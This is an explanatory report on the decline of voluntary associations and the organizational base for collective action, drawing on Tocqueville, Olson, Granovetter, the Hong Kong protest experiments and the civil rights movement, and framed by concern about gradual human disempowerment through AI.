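# The decline of associations and the organizational base for collective action

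## What associations are and why they might matter for resisting a loss of power

An association is a voluntary membership group that outlasts any single meeting or campaign. Clubs, trade unions, congregations and civic federations (bodies that join local chapters into regional and national ones) are all associations. Many social scientists hold that ordinary people resist losses of power mainly through associations, because a person acting alone has little to bargain with and no quick way to find others in the same position. Many also hold that associations have declined in the United States and other rich countries over the past half century or so. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over so much human work and social life that people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. A population with few working associations might struggle to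 resist that loss.

### The basic terms

*Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article by Banton and Sills, describes an association as a group organized around one or more common interests, and contrasts it with groups that people do not choose, such as kin groups, castes and social classes. Associations are also more durable than informal gatherings. A pickup basketball game ends when the players go home, but a parent-teacher association carries on when this year's parents leave because it has a written constitution, regular meetings and a connection to a national federation.

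In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam uses both of these examples and counts both as social capital, a wider concept that covers networks among people and the trust and habits of reciprocity that go with them. He illustrates reciprocity with a T-shirt that a volunteer fire department in Gold Beach, Oregon, printed for its fund-raising breakfast: "Come to our breakfast, we'll come to your fire." Although the slogan is worded as a trade, everyone knows the firefighters will also come for people who skipped the breakfast. Putnam calls this generalized reciprocity, the expectation that if I help you now, someone else will help me later. He compares its advantage over one-for-one favors to that of money over barter, since people can get more done when they don't have to settle every exchange immediately. Social capital can also benefit people outside the network. If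 neighbors watch one another's houses and burglary falls, a resident who is always traveling gains too.

People can use social capital for good or harm. Putnam points out that a network of friends with a norm of reciprocity enabled Timothy McVeigh to bomb the federal building in Oklahoma City.

Ties also differ in whom they connect. Bonding ties join people who are alike, as in a church women's reading group. Bridging ties cross lines of class, race, religion or party. Putnam describes a 33-year-old white accountant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, who offered a kidney to a 64-year-old black retired hospital employee he knew only from their bowling league. For people who want to resist something, bonding ties are good for solidarity, and bridging ties are better for finding allies and spreading information. Most groups do some of each. A black church in the United States, for example, brings together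 people of one race and one religion across class lines. Putnam found no reliable national measure that separates the two, so we can't tell from a count of memberships how many of them cross a social divide.

A mobilizing structure is an existing group or network through which people recruit and coordinate others for collective action, meaning any effort that many people must make together. Suppose a university raises the rent in a dormitory. A floor representative who already knows everyone knocks on doors, and by evening forty students have agreed to meet. The sociologist Doug McAdam (2001) writes in *Beyond Structural Analysis* that such established settings supply recognized leaders, channels of communication and networks of trust. An association such as a choir becomes a mobilizing structure only when somebody organizes through it.

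The organizational base is the existing associations, leaders, meeting places and ties among members that a campaign can draw on. For a campaign to keep a town's hospital open, the base consists of the congregation with a hall, the union branch with an up-to-date phone list, the sports club whose treasurer knows how to handle money, and the people in each who trust one another. One part can decline while another remains, as when a congregation loses its members but keeps its hall.

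### From Tocqueville to Putnam

A classic source for the idea that associations shield people from power is *Democracy in America* by Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who traveled through the United States in the 1830s. Tocqueville argued that in an aristocracy, a few rich people can each carry out large projects because their dependents have to help. Where citizens are equal, each person is independent but weak, and nobody can compel anybody else, so people can do large things only if they learn to combine voluntarily. Tocqueville thought the Americans had developed this skill further than any other nation. They formed associations to put on entertainments, build inns, send out missionaries and found hospitals, where the French would have looked to the government and the English to a man of rank.

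When Tocqueville heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly pledged not to drink spirits, he could not at first see why they did not simply drink water at home. He came to understand that the pledge let ordinary people set a visible example, as a great lord does by dressing plainly. In France, he guessed, each of the 100,000 would have written separately to ask the government to watch the taverns.

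Equality makes associations necessary, but it also makes them hard to form. A few nobles can easily get to know one another and agree on rules, whereas an association of weak people needs many members, who live far apart and may not know that the others exist. Tocqueville's remedies were newspapers and practice. Newspapers let scattered people discover a common purpose and then helped them keep acting together. People who meet over some small commercial affair get used to acting together, which makes larger undertakings easier. Political associations teach the same skill to more people without putting their money at risk, so he called them "large free schools".

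Tocqueville also feared that as government took over the work of associations, people might forget how to act together and then need government to do still more. He thought this could lead to a mild, all-providing government ruling over people who live apart from one another, absorbed in family and small pleasures, and who occasionally elect their own guardians. He saw associations as a substitute for the nobles who had once restrained kings. A ruler can easily oppress one isolated citizen, but an association "cannot be disposed of at pleasure, or oppressed without remonstrance", and by defending its own rights it protects everyone else's.

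Besides associations, Tocqueville relied on courts, elected local bodies and above all a free press to protect liberty. He was warier of associations with political aims. He doubted that a body with almost as much moral authority as the government would be content for long to speak without acting, and he did not treat unlimited freedom of political association as equivalent to unlimited freedom of the press. He based his argument on travel, comparison and reasoning, and could not separate the effect of associations from the effects of other differences between America and France.

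The phrase "social capital" came later, and by Putnam's count people invented it independently at least six times in the twentieth century. The earliest use he found was in 1916, when L. J. Hanifan, a supervisor of rural schools in West Virginia, used it to explain why schools do better when the community takes part in them. The urbanist Jane Jacobs, the economist Glenn Loury and the French social theorist Pierre Bourdieu each reinvented it for their own purposes, and in the late 1980s the sociologist James Coleman made it a standard term.

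*Bowling Alone* (Putnam, 1995), a journal article that preceded his book of the same main title, tied social capital back to Tocqueville. It defined the term as the features of social organization, such as networks, norms and trust, that help people coordinate and cooperate for mutual benefit. Putnam gave several reasons to expect this effect. In a dense network, news and reputations spread, so people gain less from cheating. A group that has cooperated before has a pattern to copy. Members may also come to think in terms of "we" and want the common benefit for its own sake. Putnam was more interested in how well communities work (their schools, economies and governments) than in resistance to rulers, and his data on American membership in associations are best known as evidence of decline.

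McAdam and other sociologists of protest connected associations to resistance by proposing that movements grow out of settled groups and recruit people who already have ties to them. McAdam recalls that in 1971, as an active opponent of the Vietnam War, he found his own kind of activity on the syllabus of an abnormal psychology course. The dominant view at the time was that movements arise when rapid change breaks down the social order, and that they draw in isolated and marginal people. That view predicts more protest as associations decline, whereas the newer theory predicts that protest will be harder to start and sustain.

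Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, object in turn that proponents of the newer view tend to treat mobilizing structures as already existing, when movement organizers may have created them. If organizers can readily build what they need, a weak organizational base is less of a handicap.

### Gradual disempowerment and the four links

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover or an AI system that plots against them. The paper argues that people keep large institutions roughly in line with human interests partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers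 and officials, and even an autocrat needs some cooperation. Once machines can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions need people less. Deliberate action also weakens, because a strike loses its force against an employer who can run the business without the strikers. The paper also argues that people might not notice the process and coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on influencing law and public opinion, and AI may give states enough influence over culture to make coordination harder.

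This explanation of why coordination might fail turns on incentives and on the reach of companies and states. The argument about associations adds another reason, which is that people who did notice might lack the groups through which to respond. It has four links:

1. Successful resistance to a loss of power usually needs organizations that already exist.
2. Those organizations have thinned in many rich countries.
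3. The thinning has reduced people's capacity to act together.
4. AI, by taking over parts of social and working life, would thin them further.

The conclusion about AI depends most on the need for existing organizations (link 1) and on AI's effect on them (link 4). AI could weaken associations even if they had never declined. The past decline matters because it sets the starting point and is the closest available precedent. If decades of falling membership left people as able to act as before, some further thinning might do little harm. Reduced capacity (link 3) also doesn't follow automatically from the two claims before it. People may have found other ways to organize, such as online, or there may once have been more associations than campaigns needed.

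However well organized it is, a strike or boycott also depends on somebody needing the labor, money or consent that the participants withhold. A union with full membership and able leaders would have little bargaining power against an employer who no longer needed its members, although they could still vote, sue and lobby together. Gradual disempowerment threatens people's leverage directly, while the four links concern their ability to use whatever leverage remains.

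### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theorists can explain why associations should help people resist a loss of power, and under what conditions. For example, they can model people deciding whether to join a protest and identify what an existing group would have to provide before those people would take the risk. Observation is needed to find out how often real situations meet those conditions.

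Historians and compilers of protest datasets can establish whether a group existed before the campaign that used it, and whether campaigns backed by such groups won more often. Whether the group came first needs checking case by case, given Goodwin and Jasper's objection. Selection can also bias the findings. McAdam notes that most studies of recruitment start with activists and find that they knew someone in the movement. But many people who stayed home may also have known someone in it, and may have had friends or relatives who urged them to keep out. Studies of whole movements have the same problem if they cover only famous victories, because they leave out the well-organized campaigns that failed.

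The main evidence that associations have declined comes from surveys and membership records. A survey that repeats the same question over decades can reveal a trend and help show whether individuals stopped joining or a generation of joiners died and was replaced by a less sociable one. Putnam treats this distinction as central because generational change is much harder to reverse. But a survey with a fixed list of group types may miss new kinds of group, and membership records may count people who never attend. Because the records are imperfect, Putnam looks for agreement among independent sources, as climate researchers do when they compare tree rings, polar ice and old naval temperature logs. Agreement protects against the faults of a single source, but not against a bias that all the sources share.

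Surveys are weaker at showing cause. If club members protest more than other people, the clubs may be the reason, or outgoing people may be more likely both to join clubs and to protest. A natural experiment can help separate these explanations by using a law, accident or rollout outside people's control. Suppose broadband reaches some villages two years before their neighbors because of the terrain, and club attendance then falls only in the villages with broadband. Differences in the villagers' temperaments would be unlikely to explain the decline. The result would still cover only one technology in one region over a short period.

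In a trial, researchers decide who does what, for example by choosing at random who will use a chatbot every day for a month. Trials give the cleanest comparison of any method, but they are usually small. They also cannot reproduce what happens when everyone's friends and colleagues change their habits at the same time, which is the kind of change that would stop people from attending association meetings.

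A researcher who spends months among delivery drivers or in a congregation can observe how a private grievance does or doesn't lead to a meeting, but a study of one workplace can't show how common its experience is. McAdam wants researchers to reverse the usual sequence by first using statistics to establish that a pattern exists, then doing fieldwork to find out what produces it.

The forecast about AI differs from the other links because nobody can yet observe most of what it predicts. Researchers can measure how current systems affect contact among their users and organizing at work, and they can compare AI with television and the internet. Those comparisons are weaker to the extent that AI does things no earlier medium could, such as converse with someone or do a colleague's job.

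## Theory and experiments on why people with shared interests fail to act together

Tocqueville thought equal citizens struggle to form associations because they are many, scattered and unknown to one another. The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), described an obstacle that would remain even if they knew one another's views and agreed completely. He argued that rational people in a large group will not pay or work for a shared goal, even though all of them would gain from reaching it, unless they are forced to contribute or get a separate reward for doing so.

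### Olson's argument

Olson starts with public goods, which he defines as benefits that nobody can feasibly keep from some members of a group once others have them. Economists had mostly used the term for government services such as defense and policing, but Olson applied it to any goal a group shares. If a lobby wins a tariff, every producer in the industry sells at the higher price, including those who gave the lobby nothing. Whether something is a public good depends on the group. A parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but not for people who have to buy a seat in the stands.

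The free-rider problem arises when people will get a benefit whether or not they pay for it. Each does best if others pay, and when most people reason this way, too few pay. Olson compares this to a competitive market, where farmers might all earn more if they all grew less, because the price would rise. But one farmer who cuts his own crop doesn't change the price and has less to sell. He has the same reason not to send money to a lobby for price supports.

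Olson argues that knowing the lobby will fail if everyone holds back doesn't give a sensible farmer a reason to pay. In a large group, nobody notices one missing payment, so it doesn't lead anyone else to hold back. He uses the state as his test case. Citizens feel patriotism, often share a language or religion, and all need law and order, yet no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions.

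### A campaign with 10,000 beneficiaries

Suppose a campaign to save a town's bus service costs $100,000, and success would be worth $50 to each of 10,000 residents. The total benefit would be $500,000, five times the cost. If every resident gave $10, they would cover the cost, and each would gain a net $40.

Suppose also that the chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, from zero to certainty at $100,000. A $10 gift then raises the chance by one in 10,000, which is worth half a cent to a giver who would gain $50 from success. The giver's return is the same however much the other residents give, and nearly all of the gift's value goes to the neighbors.

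In general, if a campaign costs C and success is worth V to a resident, a gift of g dollars returns g × V/C to the giver. That exceeds g only when V is larger than C, so a self-interested resident gives only if success is worth more to them than the whole campaign costs. Olson calls a group with at least one such member "privileged" and expects it to get what it wants without any organization.

Group size matters because it changes V/C, the ratio of one member's benefit to the total cost. If a campaign is worth $50 to each resident and costs $10 per resident, a town of 100 must raise $1,000, and a $10 gift returns 50 cents to the giver. With four residents, the campaign costs $40 and the same gift returns $12.50, so each resident has a reason to give unprompted. Olson calls groups like this "privileged" and very large groups "latent". Groups between the two are small enough for members to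 notice who isn't helping. They need some coordination and may or may not succeed.

The example leaves out the work and expense of organizing. Somebody has to reach the 10,000 residents, bargain over who pays what, and keep the accounts. Larger groups take more organizing, and most of it comes before the campaign has achieved anything. Olson observes that a group organized for some other purpose is already doing this, so its ability to act depends partly on whatever first brought it together. A town with a working residents' association, for example, can start its bus campaign from a membership list. Olson makes the point briefly, but it is the part of his theory that bears most directly on the organizational base.

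Olson also claimed that his conclusion doesn't depend on selfishness. He argued that even a person who cared only about others wouldn't contribute to a large group's cause, because the effect would be imperceptible. He compared contributing to trying to hold back a flood with a pail. But in the bus campaign, a $10 gift does $50 of good on average, because it has a tiny chance of deciding an outcome worth $500,000 to the town. A resident who valued the neighbors' interests as much as their own would give, so the theory relies on self-interest more than Olson allowed.

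### What a club changes

Olson's remedy is the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes. It has to be worth more to each person than the share of the cost the group asks them to bear. In the town, anything worth $10 to a resident would be enough, if only contributors can have it.

A club can supply such an incentive through its ordinary services. Suppose 4,000 residents belong to a swimming club. A season at the pool is worth $120 to each member and costs the club $70 a member to provide. If the club charges $95 in dues, people still join for the swimming, and the club has $25 left over from each member, or $100,000, which pays for the whole bus campaign. Nobody has to decide whether to donate, and a member who wants to avoid paying has to give up the pool. Olson argues that large lobbies gain their members and power in this way, as a by-product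 of other things they do, and that what the lobbying achieves is not why people join. The club could lose its surplus if a rival opened a similar pool and charged $70.

A group can apply social pressure without surplus resources. Olson counts respect and friendship as selective incentives because a group can give them to one person and withhold them from another. They work mainly where people meet face to face. In a large group, most people are strangers, and one person's failure to help does too little harm for anyone to resent it. Olson notes that farmers usually admire the neighbor who grows the most, although that neighbor does the most to lower the price for everyone else.

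A federation can apply this pressure across a large population. If the 10,000 residents are divided into 500 street associations of 20 people each, and every resident gives $10, each street raises $200 and all the streets together raise $100,000. A resident who refuses has to do so in front of 19 neighbors. But each street still has a reason to leave the collecting to the others, since its $200 returns only $2 to its own members. Olson argued that the central body must therefore offer the local groups some service they want, which in the town might be insurance or the use of a hall. He concluded that an organization that mobilizes a large group through social incentives has to be a federation of small groups.

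Olson considered one alternative, creating social pressure through the mass media. But a group would need money for the propaganda and would have trouble raising it until the propaganda had worked. He was writing in 1965, when reaching thousands of people cost far more than it does now.

Olson's main historical case is the trade union. American unions began as small local bodies in building, printing and shoemaking, and only much later organized the great steel and car factories, where workers might seem to have needed them most. Olson points out that coal miners, who worked for small firms, also organized early, though most were unskilled. This counts against the usual explanation that skilled workers organize more easily. Several of the earliest unions were also social clubs. Once a local union existed, it could require everyone in the workplace to join, as the New York shoemakers tried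 to do in 1805 by forbidding members to work for anyone who employed non-members. Unorganized workers could not have enforced such a rule. Olson considers compulsory membership the most important reason that large national unions survived, which is why laws that let workers take a union's benefits without paying can damage it so much.

Olson designed his theory for groups with economic aims and thought it of little use for studying religious and philanthropic groups, so it is a poor guide to why people support a congregation. He also allowed that guilt could act as a selective incentive, since it affects only those who don't help. But if every motive counts as such an incentive, no act of giving could contradict the theory. Olson recognized this problem and declined to use moral motives to explain any of his cases, even though people plainly have them.

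### Critical mass, monitoring and thresholds

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver objected to the claim that large size by itself prevents a group from acting. Many public goods cost the same however many people enjoy them. A campaign for a new law, for example, costs no more if the law will help a million people instead of a thousand. A larger population is also more likely to contain a few people with unusually large stakes or resources. Marwell and Oliver called such a group of early, heavy contributors a critical mass. If it can pay for the good by itself, the good can be provided even if everyone else free rides.

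Suppose that four landlords along the town's bus route would each gain $30,000 if the service were saved. None of them would pay alone, since by the rule above each dollar returns only 30 cents to the giver. But four people can meet and agree that each will pay $25,000 if the others do, which fully funds the campaign and leaves each of them $5,000 better off. The other residents don't need to organize, though the landlords need to find and trust one another, which is easier if they already belong to the same chamber of commerce. Big contributors also choose which causes to support, and money can't always replace participants. A strike, for example, needs most of the workforce to stop work, however rich its backers are.

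The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also challenged Olson's reasoning, by studying people who share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water, where each user gains by taking a little too much. His reasoning suggests that such resources will fail unless the state intervenes or someone owns them. Ostrom found many communities that had managed them for generations under their own rules. Users watched one another and punished first offenses lightly and repeated ones more heavily. She also drew on laboratory experiments in which many people were conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they believe enough others do and stop when they feel exploited.

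Knowing that others contribute can persuade conditional cooperators to contribute too, with much less need for the rewards and penalties that Olson emphasized. When a treasurer reports at each monthly meeting how many members have paid, willing members have a reason to keep paying. A stranger who appeals for money by letter can't offer the same assurance. The successful cases Ostrom studied came mostly from settings where users could observe one another and expected to keep dealing with one another. Her findings are therefore evidence against Olson's pessimism about human motives, but they also support the view that lasting groups matter.

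The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied how each person's choice depends on what others have already chosen. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one participant. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. A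 survey would find almost identical attitudes in the two crowds, but an observer who saw only the outcomes might wrongly conclude that one crowd was angry and the other content.

By the same arithmetic, one prior tie can change the outcome. If the instigator in the second crowd brings a friend who has agreed to join in whatever happens, two people are rioting, and everyone else follows in turn. A club whose members arrive together can overcome a much wider gap in thresholds, as when Black congregations in the American South brought their members into the civil rights movement as a group.

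Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small changes in their makeup than Granovetter's example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) returned to his model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior can reduce this sensitivity. People who occasionally act before enough others have joined to meet their threshold can keep a cascade going when it would otherwise stop. A population with few associations may therefore sometimes mobilize by chance.

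### Two experiments in Hong Kong

Free riding and thresholds lead to opposite predictions about someone who hears that a protest will be larger than they thought. A free rider can stay home because enough others are going, while a person with a threshold may join because the expected crowd now exceeds it. Economists call actions strategic substitutes when people do less as others do more, and strategic complements when they do more. By 2019 many theorists of protest assumed that people's decisions to participate were strategic complements.

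Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested the assumption on the July 1 march of 2016, Hong Kong's annual protest for democratic rights. A week before the march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go, and 17 percent said yes. The students also guessed how many others in the study planned to go and how many actually would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the 17 percent figure. They then asked all the students again how many would go, and paid a small bonus for accuracy. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone.

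The figure of 17 percent is high to a student who had guessed 5 and low to one who had guessed 40, so the researchers analyzed the two kinds of student separately. The 1,234 who completed every stage divide as follows:

| Student's first guess about others' plans | Effect of the news on expected turnout | Marched, without the news | Marched, with the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | Up 4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
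| Above 17 percent | Down 9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who had guessed low and learned to expect a larger crowd became less likely to march, while those who had guessed high and learned to expect a smaller one became more likely to. Both results suggest that students' decisions to march were strategic substitutes, as free riding would predict. But only 37 of the students marched. The fall is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weaker than the usual standard. The rise is much clearer statistically, although only one person in its comparison group marched.

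The researchers relied on students' own reports of whether they had attended the march. To check whether students were afraid to answer truthfully, the researchers had earlier asked them about sensitive opinions both directly and by a method that hides each individual's answer. Students reported support for Hong Kong independence about as often under both methods, so they probably had little reason to lie about attending a legal march.

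Cantoni and colleagues offer free riding as only one possible explanation for why students were less likely to march when they expected a larger turnout. Students also believed that a larger march was more likely to provoke a government crackdown, and attending a small march may be a better way to show friends one's commitment. The researchers think this pattern is most likely in long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, people may well wait for a crowd. They also note that conditional cooperation, in which people are more willing to take part when others do, can reverse the free-riding pattern.

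The news in this experiment was about students in general, and most participants probably already knew whether their close friends were going. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, therefore looked at people's own circles and at whether one protest leads to another. They offered some students at the same university HK$350, about US$45, to spend five minutes collecting information on the size of the crowd at the 2017 march, which they could do only by being there. They made some of the other students a similar offer to measure crowding in metro stations on a different weekend, to check whether the money itself was changing people's politics.

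The researchers also varied how many of a student's classmates got the protest offer. They sorted the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and aimed to make the offer to none, 1 percent, 50 percent or 75 percent of each group. Because the groups were small, the 1 percent target meant making the offer to one student or none.

Among the 849 students with complete data, the offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 1 percent, regardless of how many classmates had received it. Nobody received an offer in 2018, and the effect of the 2017 offer on attendance that year depended heavily on how many classmates had received it. Where three-quarters of a group had received the offer, students who had received it were about 8 points more likely to march in 2018 than classmates who had not. Where half had received it, the difference was about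 3 points. Students who had been the only one in their group to receive the offer appeared less likely to march in 2018, although that may be chance.

Classmates who hadn't received the offer didn't march more in 2018, even in groups where most people had. Knowing people who had marched seems not to have been enough, and Bursztyn and colleagues think going to the same march was what mattered. In the groups with many offers, the students who had received one reported more new or stronger friendships with politically active people. They were also far more likely to follow through on plans to march. Where three-quarters had received the offer, over 40 percent of those who intended to march in 2018 did. The researchers found no convincing sign that political beliefs or preferences had changed, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change. The friendship evidence is suggestive,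 because the survey came after the 2018 march and some of the friendships may have begun there.

The two experiments suggest that an organizer who can only broadcast to strangers may gain little by announcing that thousands are coming, and might even persuade some people that they aren't needed. A group whose members know one another can tell each of them who else is going and where to meet. Having many classmates who received the same offer of payment did not raise turnout at the first march, where the money was enough, but it did raise turnout a year later, after the payments had ended. The economist Noam Yuchtman, who worked on both experiments, told the American Economic Association in an interview that to produce people who stay committed to a movement, "you do that through social groups". He added that social media might help keep such groups together, which the experiment had not tested.

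This suggests that a thin organizational base would hurt a long campaign more than a single demonstration. A slow loss of power would call for a long campaign, since no one event would settle it. Yet neither experiment studied an association with officers, dues or a history. The 2017 offers seem to have helped create useful ties within a year, which partly supports Goodwin and Jasper's view that organizers can create their own mobilizing structures. But the university had already put these students in the same classes, which gave the researchers a head start.

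## Histories and datasets on whether organizations precede successful protest

Sociologists have relied heavily on the Montgomery bus boycott and the 1960 lunch counter sit-ins in arguing over whether protest needs existing organizations. Both demanded more of participants than the legal march in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment with Hong Kong students. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for more than a year, and the students who sat down at segregated lunch counters risked violence, arrest and expulsion. The evidence mostly favors the view that protest needs existing organizations, but small groups of committed activists often mattered more than large memberships.

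### From grievances to resources

Until the 1970s, most theories of protest traced it to social breakdown. Morris (1999) recalls in *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* that these theories described movements as spontaneous, unstructured and cut off from ordinary institutions. He cites the sociologist James McKee, who found that no scholar in the field had anticipated the civil rights movement. McKee blamed the assumption that Black Southerners were a backward people who couldn't change race relations by their own efforts.

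*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald 1977) questioned whether grievances explain much about when movements arise. If most societies contain enough discontent to supply a movement, differences in discontent can't explain why movements appear in some places and not others. Resource mobilization theory focuses instead on the money, labor and skills that organizers can gather, and treats movement organizations rather like firms competing for customers. McCarthy and Zald gave a large role to outsiders, including paid staff and sympathizers who contribute to causes that won't benefit them. A poor group with few associations of its own might therefore mount a movement if it found sponsors. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in her course notes *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, considers some of McCarthy and Zald's hypotheses clearly wrong and others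 quite useful.

McAdam's 1982 book on Black protest, as summarized in *Reading and Lecture notes for social movements classes* (Oliver 2014), found that outside funding for the civil rights movement rose after protest did. This is evidence against the claim that outside sponsors produced the movement. Outside money mattered more later, when it tended to go to moderate activities, and two of the more militant organizations collapsed after donors withdrew.

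McAdam and Morris therefore kept the emphasis on organization but located most of the early resources within the Black community. Morris called these resources an indigenous base. In a passage from his 1984 book, reproduced in *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement* (2023), he wrote that this base includes a dominated group's institutions, leaders, communication networks, money, organized members, music and oratory. Apart from the music and oratory, this is close to how the term "organizational base" is used in this report.

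### How Black institutions grew before the movement

In 1930 about two-thirds of Black Southerners lived in the countryside, most of them farming cotton and many in debt to a landowner. Their churches were small and poor. A minister might serve several congregations and hold other jobs. Many ministers preached obedience and a reward in heaven. As cotton prices fell and machines replaced field hands, families moved to the cities. The number of Black farm operators fell from 915,000 in 1920 to 267,000 in 1959, and by 1960 most Black Southerners lived in urban areas. City churches had more members and more money, and could pay educated ministers better. From about 1940 these churches increasingly urged their members to register to vote and supported the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which fought segregation mainly in court.

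Black colleges grew even faster from a lower base. In 1900, 2,624 students attended 99 colleges. By 1928 enrollment had reached 12,922, though all but one college failed an accreditation examination two years later. The largest gains came after 1940, partly because Southern states put money into Black colleges to keep their white universities segregated. The NAACP, founded in 1909, became a mass organization after 1930 and grew fastest in the South.

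The order of events fits the theory, since all three institutions expanded well before the protests of the mid-1950s. But political conditions improved over the same decades. Black Southerners who moved north could vote. Between 1910 and 1960, the number of Black votes in presidential elections rose by 800 percent, while the Black population rose by 92 percent. McAdam and Moore (1989), in *Politics of Black Insurgency, 1930-1975*, date the growth of both organizational strength and political opportunity to the years from 1930 to 1954, and the decline of both to the years after 1965. Because the two rose and fell together, the history of this one movement can't show how much each contributed.

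The Montgomery bus boycott shows more directly how an organizational base works. When police arrested Rosa Parks on December 1, 1955, for refusing to give up her bus seat, she was secretary of the local NAACP branch. E. D. Nixon, a former president of the branch and a leader in the railroad porters' union, arranged her bail. Jo Ann Robinson, who taught at the city's Black college and headed a Black women's political club, spent the night printing tens of thousands of leaflets on the college's duplicating machine. On Sunday ministers announced the boycott from their pulpits, and on Monday, four days after the arrest, most Black passengers stayed off the buses.

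To sustain the boycott, local leaders formed the Montgomery Improvement Association, which united groups that had often competed with one another. It chose Martin Luther King Jr. as its head, a young minister who had arrived too recently to have made many enemies. The association held mass meetings and collected money in churches, and it ran a car pool that took people to work. The boycott lasted until the Supreme Court ended bus segregation in Alabama, a ruling Morris treats as a response to the protest. He also argues that the church mattered for its culture as well as its membership, because its music and style of worship already linked people to a long tradition of resistance.

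McAdam's counts suggest that Montgomery was fairly typical. Churches, colleges and NAACP branches initiated half of the movement's events between 1955 and 1960, and another 24 percent followed from events that they had initiated. Oliver notes that these figures leave out actions by King and by newer organizations that had come out of the same institutions. The three kinds of institution used different tactics. NAACP branches went to court, churches favored boycotts and other direct action, and students held sit-ins. Of 35 NAACP leaders whose occupations McAdam traced, 30 earned their living independently of white people. This made the association much more useful, because hostile employers could not fire most of these leaders.

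McAdam himself later decided that the argument was missing a step. In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (1999), he writes that a network of Black churches doesn't explain how ministers and congregations came to see a church as a suitable place from which to organize protest. Somebody had to persuade them, which McAdam calls social appropriation. Once it succeeds, he expects people to join quickly, because they want to keep the approval of those who give their lives meaning. This motive resembles Olson's social incentives, except that the group must first come to regard protest as something its members owe one another. Social appropriation also partly answers Goodwin and Jasper's objection that organizers create their own mobilizing structures, since organizers in the South created theirs out of congregations that had been meeting for decades.

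### Who went to Mississippi

To avoid looking only at activists, McAdam studied Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that brought mostly white college students to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach. Volunteers had to apply in advance, and the applications survived. McAdam compared 720 applicants who went with 241 who were accepted but withdrew.

Both groups supported the cause, and the volunteers were not much more committed to it. But the volunteers belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other people who were going. *Activism and social linkages* (Milan 2017) quotes the conclusion of McAdam's book on the project: "Attitudes dispose people to action; social structures enable them to act on these dispositions." Those who were still politically active two decades later also had stronger ties to organizations and other activists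 than those who had stopped.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that the volunteers simply cared more. Some lasting trait, such as confidence or sociability, may still have led people both to join groups and to take part. The study also includes only people who had already applied, so it offers little evidence about why most students never did.

### Which cities had sit-ins in 1960

On February 1, 1960, four first-year students at a Black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter, were refused service, and stayed. Within two months students had held sit-ins in every Southern state except Mississippi. Some scholars saw the wave as spontaneous, but Morris argued that churches and established movement organizations had planned and coordinated it. Both sides relied mainly on evidence from cities where sit-ins had taken place, and on witnesses who had reasons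 to shade their accounts. In 1960 local protesters wanted to avoid the charge that outside agitators had led them, and later leaders of national organizations wanted credit for the sit-ins.

In *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion*, Andrews and Biggs (2006) studied 334 Southern cities with at least 10,000 residents, at least 1,000 of them Black, including cities that had no sit-ins. Sit-ins took place in 66 of the cities between February 1 and April 14. For each city and each day except Sundays, they estimated the chance that a first sit-in would begin, given the city's characteristics and what had already happened elsewhere. This let them simultaneously study where protest started and how it spread.

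Andrews and Biggs compared three movement organizations. The NAACP was the largest, with branches in 206 of the cities and separate college chapters in 15. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), a network of activist ministers that grew out of the Montgomery boycott, had affiliates in 34. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which had first used the sit-in in Chicago in 1943, had chapters in only 12. The table gives the main results from the model that Andrews and Biggs preferred. A multiplier of 2 means the feature doubled the odds of a first sit-in on any given day, and a p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for ruling out chance.

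| Feature | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CORE chapter | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| NAACP college chapter | 2.14 | 0.04 |
| SCLC affiliate | 1.94 | 0.07 |
| NAACP youth council | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| NAACP membership (per unit of its square root) | 0.985 | 0.18 |
| Black college students (per 2.7-fold increase) | 1.92 | Below 0.01 |
| New sit-in in a city whose newspaper circulates locally | 2.88 | 0.01 |
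| State poll tax | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Location in the Deep South | 0.13 | Below 0.01 |

In a typical city, with an NAACP branch but no other movement organization, the chance of a first sit-in on a given day was 0.22 percent. A CORE chapter raised it to 0.64 percent. Having 425 Black college students instead of 16 raised it to 1.97 percent. Over four weeks at those daily rates, the chance of a sit-in would have been about 5 percent in the typical city, 14 percent in the city with a CORE chapter, and 38 percent in the city with more students.

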